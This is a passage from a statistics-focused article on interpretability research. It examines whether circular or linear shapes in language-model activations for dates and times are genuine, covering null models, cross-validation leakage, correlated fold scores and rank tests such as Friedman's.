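The line bends into an arch because the dissimilarities level off, which makes the two extremes closer together than they would be on a straight line. Diaconis and colleagues add that for dissimilarities of this kind, the first coordinate always rises along the line while the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

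The semicircle was the best shape for the years of the twentieth century in most models. Gradual change produces this kind of bend when similarity fades with distance, so the curve may well be present in the activations without needing an explanation specific to years.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, produces waves for a related reason. Suppose the activations for neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.6, those for months two apart have 0.2, and other pairs have none, with December and January counting as neighbours. The correlation then depends only on the gap between months around the ring, and any correlation matrix of this kind has sine and cosine waves as its components. After subtracting the mean, the slowest pair of waves accounts for 48% of the variance and the next pair for 30%. Plotting the months on the first two components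 gives a perfect circle, even though only months one or two apart are correlated.

Shinn (2023) called such waves phantom oscillations when they appear in data that do not oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, warn that a pattern that feels simple and intuitive can mislead, because these methods optimise particular statistics of the data. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example from neuroscience. Every neuron produces the same single bump of activity z(t), but neuron i has a small time shift τᵢ because researchers recorded the neurons in different sessions. Its response is approximately

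$$y_i(t) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t),$$

where aᵢ is the neuron's strength. The shifts add a component shaped like the slope of the bump, and the next term in the expansion adds one shaped like its curvature. Together the three components resemble a series of waves, though each neuron only went up and down once.

For data on an open range, such as years, the length of the range determines the length of the waves. In the voting model, the waves are about 1.7 and 1.0 times as long as the range. Over a century they would be 171 and 98 years long, and somebody could easily mistake the second for a hundred-year cycle. An easy way to check is to repeat the analysis on fifty years of data, because an artefact of this kind shrinks roughly in proportion to the range, while a real ten-year cycle stays at ten years.

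### Plots of class averages

Many published circles consist of averages, with one point for each month or weekday. Averaging reduces noise, but it also hides how noisy the individual activations are. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1 and single activations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 in each direction. With 400 prompts per month, the averages scatter by only 5/√400 = 0.25. They form a neat ring, even though one can barely tell the month from a single activation.

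Bassi and Tomar analysed the average activation for each nesting depth of brackets. They acknowledge that a one-dimensional pattern among these averages does not show that individual tokens lie near a curve, since the tokens for one depth may form several separate groups. One component explained over 90% of the variance among the averages, but this may not reflect an ordering by depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 pointed in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Ten averages in one place and an eleventh elsewhere would put all the variance on one component without any ordering. Bassi and Tomar also found features that peak at particular depths, so their case does not depend on this percentage.

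### A ladder of null models

A null model lacks the claimed structure by construction, so running the same analysis on it shows how good a score can get without that structure. Different null models remove different things, and the later ones in this table are generally harder to beat:

| Null model | What it preserves | What a better score on the real data rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across prompts | activations and the mix of labels | the method finds this shape in anything |
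| Labels shuffled across values, so that all prompts about May become, say, October | separate groups for each value | the values are merely distinguishable |
| Randomly initialised network | architecture, prompts and tokens | the pattern comes from the input and the architecture |
| Trained embeddings with random layers above them | what the input vectors already contain | the later layers add nothing |
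| Smooth surrogate that does not wrap around | gradual change with the label, and noise | smoothness alone produces the loop |

Shuffling labels across values matters most when there are few distinct labels. If the twelve months form twelve separate groups in no particular order, a linear map can still send them to a circle in calendar order, and new prompts about the same months will land in the right places. The circle then fits much better than it does when labels are shuffled across prompts. But it fits just as well when the labels for May and October are swapped, so the shuffle across values shows that the good fit is not evidence of calendar order in the activations. A random network can show this too, because it may keep different month tokens apart without having learned their order.

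To build the smooth surrogate for dates, a researcher can measure how the similarity of activations declines with the gap between two dates, using only pairs in the same calendar year that are at most six months apart. The researcher then extends this decline to longer gaps and draws random activations with the resulting similarities, which makes January and December the least similar months in the surrogate. If the circle still wins on the surrogate about as clearly as on the real data, its win on the real data is no evidence that dates wrap around.

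Random rotations of the activations are another common control, but they are useless for stress and ridge regression scores because they leave both unchanged. Rotation preserves every distance, and the linear map fitted by ridge regression rotates to compensate. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because those claims depend on the model's own axes.

### What shuffled labels showed

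Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels on every task and refitted the best shape. These are the values of −log S for two tasks:

| Model | Dates, shuffled | Dates, real | Time of day, shuffled | Time of day, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.995 | 1.927 | 0.987 | 1.210 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.855 | 2.930 | 0.978 | 1.044 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 0.806 | 2.369 | 0.683 | 1.151 |

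The shape is a circle in every case except time of day in gemma-2-2b-it, where it is a semicircle. The date scores drop sharply, so the method does not find a circle in everything. The time-of-day scores drop much less. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the gap is 0.066, so the real labels reduce stress by only about 6%. Tiblias and colleagues separately report that they found a clear circle for time of day at the time itself, but could not recover a well-organised shape at the end of the prompt. They suggest that the two times in each prompt interfere with each other.

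A shuffled score close to 1 may look like leftover structure, but it is about what a circle gets from noise. Let d be the ideal distance between two random labels and D the distance between their projected activations. If the projection has nothing to do with the labels, the lowest expected stress, with the best possible scaling, is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{(\mathbb{E}\,d)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,d^2}\cdot\frac{(\mathbb{E}\,D)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,D^2}.$$

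For a circle with evenly spread labels, the first fraction is 8/π². The second is π/4 if the projected points form a round Gaussian cloud in a plane. The stress S is then 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, and the score −log S is 1.01. For a line, the fractions are 2/3 and 2/π, so the stress is 0.58 and the score is 0.55.

So the circle scores 0.46 higher than the line even when the activations have no relation to the labels. On the time-of-day task in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the resampled scores were 1.21 for the circle and 0.72 for the line, a difference of 0.49. Almost all of that difference could come from the scoring method. The published controls can't show whether it does, because they include only the winning shape. Every candidate should go through the same shuffle so that each can be compared with its own noise score.

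Scoring higher than a shuffle shows only that the activations are somehow related to the label. On the date task in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, six of the seven shapes scored above 1.2, while no shuffled score in any task exceeded 1.0. A circle, a semicircle and a line can all outscore the shuffle on the same activations, and so could a model that distinguished only the first half of the year from the second. Choosing a circle over a semicircle requires either a null model in which dates change smoothly without wrapping around or a direct comparison of the two shapes.

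### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the number of tests, identified regions of the salmon's brain as responding to the emotions in the photographs. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem.

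Its demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. When the researchers fed it 300 film reviews, several of its principal components still correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected). A simple classifier trained on its activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The correlations would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about its input words.

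The paper's remedy is a randomisation test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network, then on B randomised networks, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks produce a circle at least as good as the trained network's, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, the smallest value possible with 100 random networks. If the researcher picked the best of 32 layers in the trained network, they also have to pick the best of 32 in each random network.

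The paper applied this test to three claims, with 100 randomised networks each:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m:** here the random networks kept their trained embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference was clearly significant.

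The location result shows why the choice of null model matters. Most of the map of the world was already in the embeddings, but a comparison with guessing makes the trained layers seem responsible for it. A random network is still a low bar by the paper's own account, and a trained model can beat it with any learned arrangement of the dates.

### Explanations that fit equally well

The position paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

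| Failure | Meaning | Example with dates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | results vary with the sample, seed or settings, or lack a correction for multiple tests | the winner changes between resamples |
| Misspecification | even the best candidate fits poorly | every shape has high stress |
| Non-identifiability | incompatible explanations fit equally well | six shapes tie on a task with two labels |
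| Mismatch between measurement and claim | the measured quantity is not what the claim is about | a circle that a linear map can recover becomes "the model computes with a circle" |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems because collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Its example is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Running more inputs cannot distinguish these circuits, and preferring the smallest leaves a tie between A and B.

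Interventions can distinguish them. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes.

Two shapes can also fit the same data equally well. A continuous circle and a ring of seven separate points predict identical positions for the seven weekdays, so more prompts about weekdays would make their scores more precise but leave them equal. Gupta and colleagues made progress by looking for activations between the weekdays, where the two hypotheses differ. When no such observation is available, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, which for weekdays would be "a ring, continuous or discrete".

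### Testing whether the analysis can recover a known shape

Before trusting an analysis that names a winner, a researcher can check how often it names the right one. The check uses simulated activations whose shape is known:

1. Pick a true shape and place the real labels on it.
2. Embed the points in a space as large as the model's, and add noise with the same scatter as real activations that share a label. Adjust the size of the shape until its held-out stress matches the real data, for example 0.10 for dates.
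3. Run the complete analysis, with the same number of prompts, the same dimension, the same penalty and the same rule for declaring a winner.
4. Repeat a few hundred times for each shape, and count the verdicts.

The noise level matters a great deal. Nearly any method can recover a circle from clean data, so a test on clean data shows little. The simulated shapes should also include some that are missing from the candidate list, to see which candidate gets the credit for them. With invented numbers, 200 simulations per row might give:

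| True shape | Circle wins | Semicircle wins | Line wins | Cluster wins | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 156 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Semicircle | 22 | 118 | 16 | 0 | 44 |
| Line | 2 | 41 | 121 | 0 | 36 |
| Unordered clusters | 31 | 20 | 9 | 12 | 128 |
| Irregular open curve (not a candidate) | 64 | 88 | 10 | 0 | 38 |

This analysis finds a true circle 78% of the time. It is more useful to know how often a verdict of "circle" is correct, which depends on which alternatives are plausible. If the truth must be a circle, a semicircle or a line, all equally likely beforehand, a verdict of "circle" is right in 156 of 180 cases, or 87%. With all five rows equally likely, it is right in 156 of 275, or 57%. The analysis also recognised true clusters in only 12 of 200 runs, so when it rejects a cluster shape, that is weak evidence against clusters.

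A recovery test is reliable only if its simulations resemble the real data. Real activations for one date may form several groups or scatter more in some months than in others, and simple noise has neither property. Adding residuals from the real activations instead of artificial noise makes the simulation more realistic.

### Rejecting a null model does not establish the alternative

Rejecting a null model rules out only one explanation, so the dates may not lie on a circle even if the circle beats every null model in the ladder. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) are careful about this distinction in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, which tests whether token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input, lie on a smooth surface without sharp bends.

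Their test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth surface, this count grows like r raised to the dimension of the surface, so plotting the log of the count against log r gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. The test rejects the null hypothesis that the surface is smooth around that token if the slope changes significantly, at a threshold of 0.001.

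| Model | Tokens tested | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

The test rejected smoothness for fewer than 0.14% of tokens, but the paper's title is so strong because a single genuine exception is enough to refute smoothness everywhere. The test does not show that the other tokens are smooth, because failing to reject a null hypothesis is uninformative here.

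Robinson and colleagues also say that their test's rejections do not permit them to infer what the embeddings look like instead. The surface might have a sharp point near a token, or narrow to a pinch somewhere. It might even be smooth but more tightly curved than they assumed, since they had to estimate the permitted curvature from plots. Similarly, rejecting a smooth surrogate that does not wrap around would be good evidence against that surrogate, but an ellipse, an irregular loop and a ring of twelve clusters would all remain possible.

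## What to hold out and what counts as one observation

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the linear map has 3,072 weights for each coordinate of a shape, but Tiblias and colleagues fitted it to at most 500 activations. Even with their small penalty, almost any shape will fit those activations nearly perfectly.

Bassi and Tomar used ridge regression to predict the order of magnitude of numbers. R², the share of variance that the predictions account for, exceeded 0.93 on the training data in all three of their models, but the best test scores were between 0.54 and 0.69. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, R² was negative on the test data, so guessing the average every time would have worked better.

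Only unseen data can score a shape, but data can be unseen in several ways.

### Prompts, templates, values, concepts and models

| Held out | Example with dates | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | the same template with other names and actions | the fit carries over to new prompts of the same kind |
| Templates | fit on birthdays, score on train tickets | the fit does not depend on one wording |
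| Label values | fit without April, score April | the shape predicts where unseen dates fall |
| Concepts | settle the method on dates, score it on times of day | other cyclic concepts have this shape too |
| Models | settle the shape in Llama, score it in Qwen and Gemma | the shape is not peculiar to one model |

Holding out a model or a concept differs from the other kinds of holdout because only the shape and the rules for choosing a layer, a token position and a penalty carry over. A linear map fitted to one model can't be applied to another whose activations have a different number of dimensions, so the researcher has to fit a new map with some of the new model's prompts.

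The unit of replication is the kind of thing a claim generalises over, and the sample size is the number of those units tested. If 500 birthday prompts are run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sample size is 500 for a claim about how that model handles such prompts, but one for a claim about language models in general, because all the prompts were run on the same model.

### Leaving out whole months

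Tiblias and colleagues split their prompts into ten folds, fitted each shape on nine and scored it on the tenth. They don't mention grouping the prompts by date. If the dates were spread evenly over the year, 71% of the test prompts would share a date with at least one of the 450 fitting prompts, and 98% would fall within a day of one. A random split therefore mostly tests whether the map still works with new names, actions and competing dates, and hardly tests whether a circle predicts the position of a date absent from the fitting prompts.

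Leaving out a whole month does. Suppose the ideal positions of the months are twelve equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and ignore noise and the penalty. The table gives the distance between a month's predicted and ideal positions for three possible arrangements of the activations:

| Arrangement of the months in the activations | Error with a random split | Error with the month left out |
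|---|---|---|
| A flat circle | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth change, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.2 between months two apart | 0 | 0.16 |
| Twelve unrelated groups, all equally far apart | 0 | 1.09 |

If the months are unrelated groups, the other eleven give no information about where April belongs, so the map places April at their average position, just past the centre of the circle on the side opposite April. A random split cannot detect this failure, because the map was also fitted to April examples. But activations that change smoothly through the calendar do almost as well on left-out months as activations that form a true circle, so success on this test is better evidence of calendar order than of a circle.

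It also matters which month the researcher holds out. Suppose the activations form a flat circle and the researcher fits a line. If April is held out, the line's map puts it in late February, an error of 1.6 months, but if December is held out, the map puts it where June belongs. December's error is larger because its neighbours depend on whether the year wraps around, while April comes between March and May on both shapes. A researcher who wants to tell a circle from a line should therefore include the months around New Year among those held out.

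Stress compares distances between pairs of held-out prompts. If these prompts are all about April, no ideal distance exceeds 0.5, and the score measures whether April has the right length but not whether it is in the right place. One solution is to also hold out some prompts from the other months and compute stress only over pairs that include exactly one April prompt.

Another option is to leave out several values together. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) do this when they compare models of the brain by how well they predict the distances between brain responses to different images. They leave out at least three images at a time, because two would give only one distance. Their rule of thumb, which they call ad hoc, would divide twelve months into three folds of four. It would divide seven weekdays into only two folds, and a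 circle's fit to three or four days would be weak evidence for it, since any three points not in a straight line lie on some circle.

### Choices that leak

Leakage happens when held-out data influences a fit or a choice made before scoring. It usually comes from decisions around the regression, such as the choice of layer, and can occur even when the regression itself is fit only on training data.

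Bassi and Tomar report the best test score across layers, so they use the same data to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, the best accuracy was 53.8%. With 1,000 test tokens, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If all 26 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would overstate the layer's accuracy by about three points. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual overestimate is probably smaller. It is too small to affect a comparison with random guessing, which would be right 9% of the time, but it could matter for a comparison with Gemma-2-9B, which scored 52.5%.

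How a researcher chooses the layer affects which shapes the comparison favors. If the researcher picks the layer where the circle scores best and then compares all seven shapes there, the circle has an unfair advantage. Scoring each shape at its own best layer inflates all the scores, especially the noisiest ones.

Choosing a subspace can be worse. Suppose the activations are pure noise, and a researcher computes the correlation of each of the 3,072 dimensions with the date over all 500 prompts, keeps the 50 strongest, and then runs cross-validation on those. By chance alone, all 50 will have correlations, positive or negative, of at least about 0.11. These correlations tend to hold in the test folds too, because the researcher also used the test prompts to select the dimensions, so the regression seems to work on unseen data. Steps that don't use the labels, such as subtracting the mean,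 leak much less.

A similar problem arises when choosing the period of a circle. Someone who tries every period from 2 to 100 on all the numbers and then cross-validates only the best one has already used the test folds to choose it.

### Nested cross-validation and a final set

Nested cross-validation keeps these choices away from the data that score them:

1. Divide the units, for instance prompts or months, into ten outer folds.
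2. Set one outer fold aside. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine, and use it to choose the layer, the penalty and any period.
3. Fit every shape on those nine folds with the chosen settings, and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other outer folds, and average the ten scores.

With 32 layers, seven shapes and ten inner folds, this takes 22,400 inner fits, which is feasible because each is a small regression. The result is a score for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Different outer folds may choose different layers, and the researcher should report which. If the choices are as scattered as 3, 16 and 27, rather than close together like 15, 16 and 17, the data barely determine the layer.

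Nested cross-validation does not protect against a researcher who sees the result, rewords the prompts and runs the analysis again. To guard against this, a study needs a final set that is scored only once, after every decision is fixed. Prompts are easy to hold out. Tiblias and colleagues generated 1,992 date prompts, so even if a model answered only half of them correctly, almost 500 activations would be left over after the cap. Months are harder to hold out because there are only twelve, and a researcher who wants to keep two for the final test has to set them aside at the start.

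### How repeated looks wear out held-out data

Suppose the activations contain no information about whether a date falls in the first or second half of the year. A researcher has 400 held-out prompts and 101 rules that guess at random, and measures each rule's accuracy on those prompts. The researcher reverses the guesses of the rules that score below 50%, which raises the average accuracy to 52%, and then takes a majority vote of all 101 rules. The vote is right about 66% of the time on the held-out prompts but only 50% of the time on new prompts.

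The best single rule would have scored only about 57%. The vote does better because it uses what the researcher learned from all 101 looks. Its score is six standard errors above chance, so it would still be significant after a correction for 102 tests. Researchers rarely do anything this blatant, but they make the same mistake when they drop a template, then change the penalty, then exclude short prompts, each time because the held-out score improved.

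Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to use the same held-out set for many questions. The researcher never sees the set and instead submits each question to a program, which computes the answer on both the fitting data and the held-out data. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the program returns the answer from the fitting data. Otherwise it returns the held-out answer, also with noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which the researcher needs a new held-out set.

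Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the researcher asks about a new penalty. If the circle's −log S is 2.30 by cross-validation on the fitting data and 2.26 on the held-out data, the program returns 2.30, and the researcher learns only that the two roughly agree. If the held-out value is 2.05, the program might return 2.08. The researcher then knows that the improvement was mostly overfitting, but not the exact held-out score, which makes it harder to tailor the next attempt to those prompts.

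The basic guarantee covers averages of a bounded quantity over independent data points. Stress is a ratio computed over pairs, so the guarantee does not directly apply to it. A few hundred prompts is also a small sample for a method that adds noise to its answers. With synthetic prompts, it is simpler to generate a fresh held-out set after every round. Reuse is a more serious problem when researchers cannot generate new examples, as with months, weekdays and families of language models.

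### Why fifty scores are not fifty observations

Repeating ten-fold cross-validation five times gives 50 scores for each shape, but these scores are based on mostly the same data. Within one repetition, any two fitting sets share eight of their nine folds, and the five repetitions only reshuffle the same 500 prompts.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, measured the consequences in a simulation with 90 data points and 1,000 features, which is even more lopsided than the activations. Standard 90% confidence intervals should miss the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. For n data points in folds of m points each, the variance of the average error is

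$$\frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n},$$

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The standard interval assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero. With 500 points and ten folds, the variance is 0.002a₁ + 0.098a₂ + 0.9a₃. If both covariances are just 0.5% of a₁, it rises from 0.002a₁ to 0.007a₁.

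One run of cross-validation does not contain enough information to estimate these covariances, and Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no unbiased estimator of the variance exists for a single run. Bates and colleagues instead repeatedly hold out a fold, run cross-validation on the rest and measure how far its estimate is from the error on the held-out fold. They call this nested cross-validation too, although they use it to measure uncertainty rather than to choose settings. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the standard ones and generally missed the true error at close to the intended rate. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) applies the method to survival data and reports that it needs many repetitions when features outnumber observations, as they do here.

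Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed a much cheaper correction. It assumes that any two of the J scores have a correlation ρ equal to the share of the data in the test fold, which is 0.1 for ten folds. If s² is the variance among the scores, the estimated variance of their mean becomes

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)s^2 = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2.$$

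For 50 scores, 1/J is 0.02 and the test fold is one ninth the size of the fitting set, so the factor rises from 0.02 to 0.131. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it increases √(0.131/0.02), or about 2.6, times.

To see what this does to a comparison, take the circle's leads in the resampled scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and suppose that they came from 50 fold scores, with invented standard deviations:

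| Comparison | Lead in −log S | Standard deviation over 50 scores | Lead in usual standard errors | Lead in corrected standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle over line | 0.41 | 0.25 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| Circle over discrete circle | 0.06 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

With the corrected standard error, the circle's lead over the line is still clearly significant, but its lead over the discrete circle is not (p = 0.41, compared with p = 0.04 using the usual standard error).

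Adding repetitions to get 5,000 scores instead of 50 would make the usual standard error ten times smaller but shrink the corrected one by only 8%, because the second term stays at 1/9. The correction is still rough. Bates and colleagues object that corrections of this type do not estimate the covariance that causes the problem, and the true correlation may well differ from 0.1.

Bootstrap resamples are not independent observations either. Tiblias and colleagues give the circle's score on the date task as 2.268 with a standard error of 0.004, based on 500 resamples. If they divided the standard deviation by √500, as the small value suggests, the resamples had a standard deviation of about 0.09. That standard deviation already estimates roughly how much the score would change with new prompts, so it needs no division. The discrete circle's score of 2.211 is 0.057 lower, well within this range,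 although a proper comparison would use the spread of the difference between the two scores in each resample. Treating the 500 resamples as independent blocks in a rank test also wrongly counts them as separate observations.

Another of their tests has the opposite problem, too few scores. For a two-dimensional shape that combines durations and starting dates, they compared real labels with shuffled ones and got p = 0.031 in all three models. Their control tests used five folds, and 0.031 is 1/32, the smallest p-value that a one-sided signed-rank test can produce from five pairs, however large the difference. The scores, at least 2.17 for real labels and at most 0.52 for shuffled ones, are more convincing than the p-value.

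Cross-validation also estimates the error of a fitting method more than the error of any particular fit. Bates and colleagues proved for ordinary least squares that, with the features fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the map fitted to the same data. They found a weak relation when the fit included a penalty on the weights. Cross-validation still works for choosing between a circle and a line, where the particular map doesn't matter. But a researcher who wants to use one map in later experiments, such as to alter the model's activations, should test that map on fresh prompts.

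### Resampling models and label values

All these corrections concern prompts. They leave out the uncertainty that comes from having studied these particular models and these particular label values.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with subjects and images. In simulations, Schütt and colleagues compared two models of the brain that were equally good on average over 1,000 images. Each experiment used a small random sample of those images, in which one model usually had a slight advantage by chance. When tests accounted only for variation between subjects, this advantage led to false positives, and adding subjects raised the false positive rate, which reached 60% with 40 subjects. More subjects made the estimate for the sampled images more precise but gave no information about the other images. Tests that also resampled the images kept the rate below 5%.

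Resampling both at once brings its own error. The variance of a result has a part due to subjects, a part due to images, and a part due to measurement noise and interactions between the two. Resampling subjects and images together counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by combining three bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{images}}\right) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}.$$

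Suppose the true parts of the variance are 1 for subjects, 4 for images and 2 for noise, a total of 7. Resampling only subjects gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling only images gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The formula returns 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. This version is approximate, and the full one includes correction factors for small samples. When a bootstrap draws the same image twice, the distance between the two copies is zero in the data and in every model. This makes all the models look better, so Schütt and colleagues leave such pairs out. The same problem arises when a bootstrap draws the same month twice.

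In studies of shapes, language models correspond to subjects, and label values or whole concepts correspond to images. The claim that language models represent cyclic concepts in general as circles therefore needs a sample of cyclic concepts. Weekdays, months, dates and hours are only four, with a good deal of overlap, and neither thousands of extra prompts nor more models tested on the same few concepts can make up for that.

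Some claims need no such sample. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that included all five fingers, so there were no others to generalise to. The seven weekdays and the twelve months are also complete sets. A researcher who has studied every month does not have to allow for unstudied months, although leaving out April is still a useful test of whether the circle makes correct predictions. Historical years, cities and whole numbers are different, since any study uses only some of them.

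The number of models is a tighter limit. In the simulations by Schütt and colleagues, the corrected bootstrap was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 images. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, an earlier software package, requires at least 12 subjects for its standard test. The circle beat the line on dates in seven language models, but these come from only three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). The consistent win is encouraging, but if each family counts as one observation, it is statistically closer to three case studies. Three wins out of three have a two-sided p-value of 0.25, which is the lowest this test can give with three families, so no result from them could be significant.

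### When several shapes predict well

A shape can predict held-out data well without being the right one. Schütt and colleagues warn against treating a model's significant predictions as evidence for that model in particular, which they call the single-model-significance fallacy. Even very different representations usually agree to some extent, because each tends to represent similar inputs similarly.

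They recommend comparing each model with its rivals and with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the score that the true model would reach given the noise and the differences between subjects. To get a lower bound on the ceiling, they average the distances from all subjects but one and use that average to predict the remaining subject's distances. For dates, a researcher could average the distances between months in six language models and test how well the average predicts the distances in a seventh. If the average predicts much better than the circle does, the language models share some structure that the circle lacks. If the circle does about as well, the data give no reason to reject it, but an irregular loop might do equally well.

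More held-out data cannot distinguish shapes that the method treats as the same. Supervised multidimensional scaling applies a linear map before it measures distances, and a linear map can stretch an ellipse into a circle. A model whose dates lie on a long, thin ellipse, with January and July far apart and April and October close together, could score perfectly as a circle on every held-out prompt, month and template. So could a model whose dates lie on a circle that ripples up and down in a third dimension, because the map can ignore that dimension. To tell these shapes apart, a researcher has to compare distances in the original activations.

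## Testing the candidates against each other by rank

Held-out stress measures how well each shape fits one model's activations. A claim about several models requires combining their scores, which don't share a common scale. Rank tests avoid this problem by using only the order of the shapes within each model.

### Why ranks

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the discrete circle scores higher than the line on dates, 2.211 to 1.854. It scores lower on seasons, 2.916 to 6.310, because its ideal distances are impossible to satisfy there. The line looks far better when the scores are averaged over the two tasks, 4.08 to 2.56, but only because of the season task. Averaging ranks instead prevents that one extreme score from deciding the comparison. The discrete circle ranks second on dates and seventh on seasons, for an average of 4.5, while the line ranks fifth on both, for an average of 5.

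Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended rank tests for a similar problem in machine learning, comparing several algorithms on multiple datasets. Score differences on unrelated datasets may not be comparable, and there are usually too few datasets to check whether the differences are normally distributed. Rank tests don't require comparable or normally distributed differences. They also give the same result whether researchers report S or −log S for each model, since both put the shapes in the same order from best to worst.

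The drawback of ranks is that they discard the size of a lead. On dates, the circle beats the semicircle by 0.069 in gemma-2-2b and by 0.229 in its instruction-tuned version, but each lead counts as one rank.

### The Friedman test on calendar dates

The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks of k candidates over N blocks differ more than chance would explain. Its null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally good. Tiblias and colleagues published resampled scores for seven models, which gives seven blocks if each model counts once. These are the ranks on the date task, with 1 for the best score and "I" for an instruction-tuned model:

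| Shape | Llama 8B-I | Llama 3B-I | Llama 3B | Qwen-I | Qwen | Gemma-I | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Semicircular | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.29 |
| Log-semicircular | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.43 |
| Discrete circular | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.71 |
| Linear | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.57 |
| Log-linear | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
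| Cluster | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |

If R_j is the average rank of shape j, the Friedman statistic is

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

With seven models and seven shapes, the factor in front is 84/56 = 1.5. The squared average ranks add up to 137.67, and subtracting 112 leaves 25.67, so the statistic is 1.5 × 25.67 = 38.5. Its largest possible value is N(k − 1) = 42, which it reaches when every model ranks the shapes identically. Under the null hypothesis, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 6 degrees of freedom and exceeds 12.6 about 5% of the time.

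That approximation is conservative, meaning that it rejects too rarely. Iman and Davenport proposed a correction in 1980, which Demšar prefers:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\,\chi_F^2}{N(k-1)-\chi_F^2} = \frac{6 \times 38.5}{42 - 38.5} \approx 66.$$

The threshold for this version, from an F distribution with 6 and 36 degrees of freedom, is about 2.4. Demšar's rule of thumb is to use the chi-squared approximation only with more than ten blocks and more than five candidates. The seven models here are slightly too few blocks, but the statistic is so close to its maximum that the conclusion is not in doubt.

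The result shows only that the seven shapes are not all equally good, and the two worst shapes would be enough to produce it. If the log-linear and cluster shapes always came sixth and seventh and the other five all had an average rank of 3, the statistic would still be 27. Judging the circle requires comparing it with the other shapes in pairs.

### The critical difference

The Nemenyi test compares all pairs after a significant Friedman test. Two shapes differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

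$$\mathrm{CD} = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

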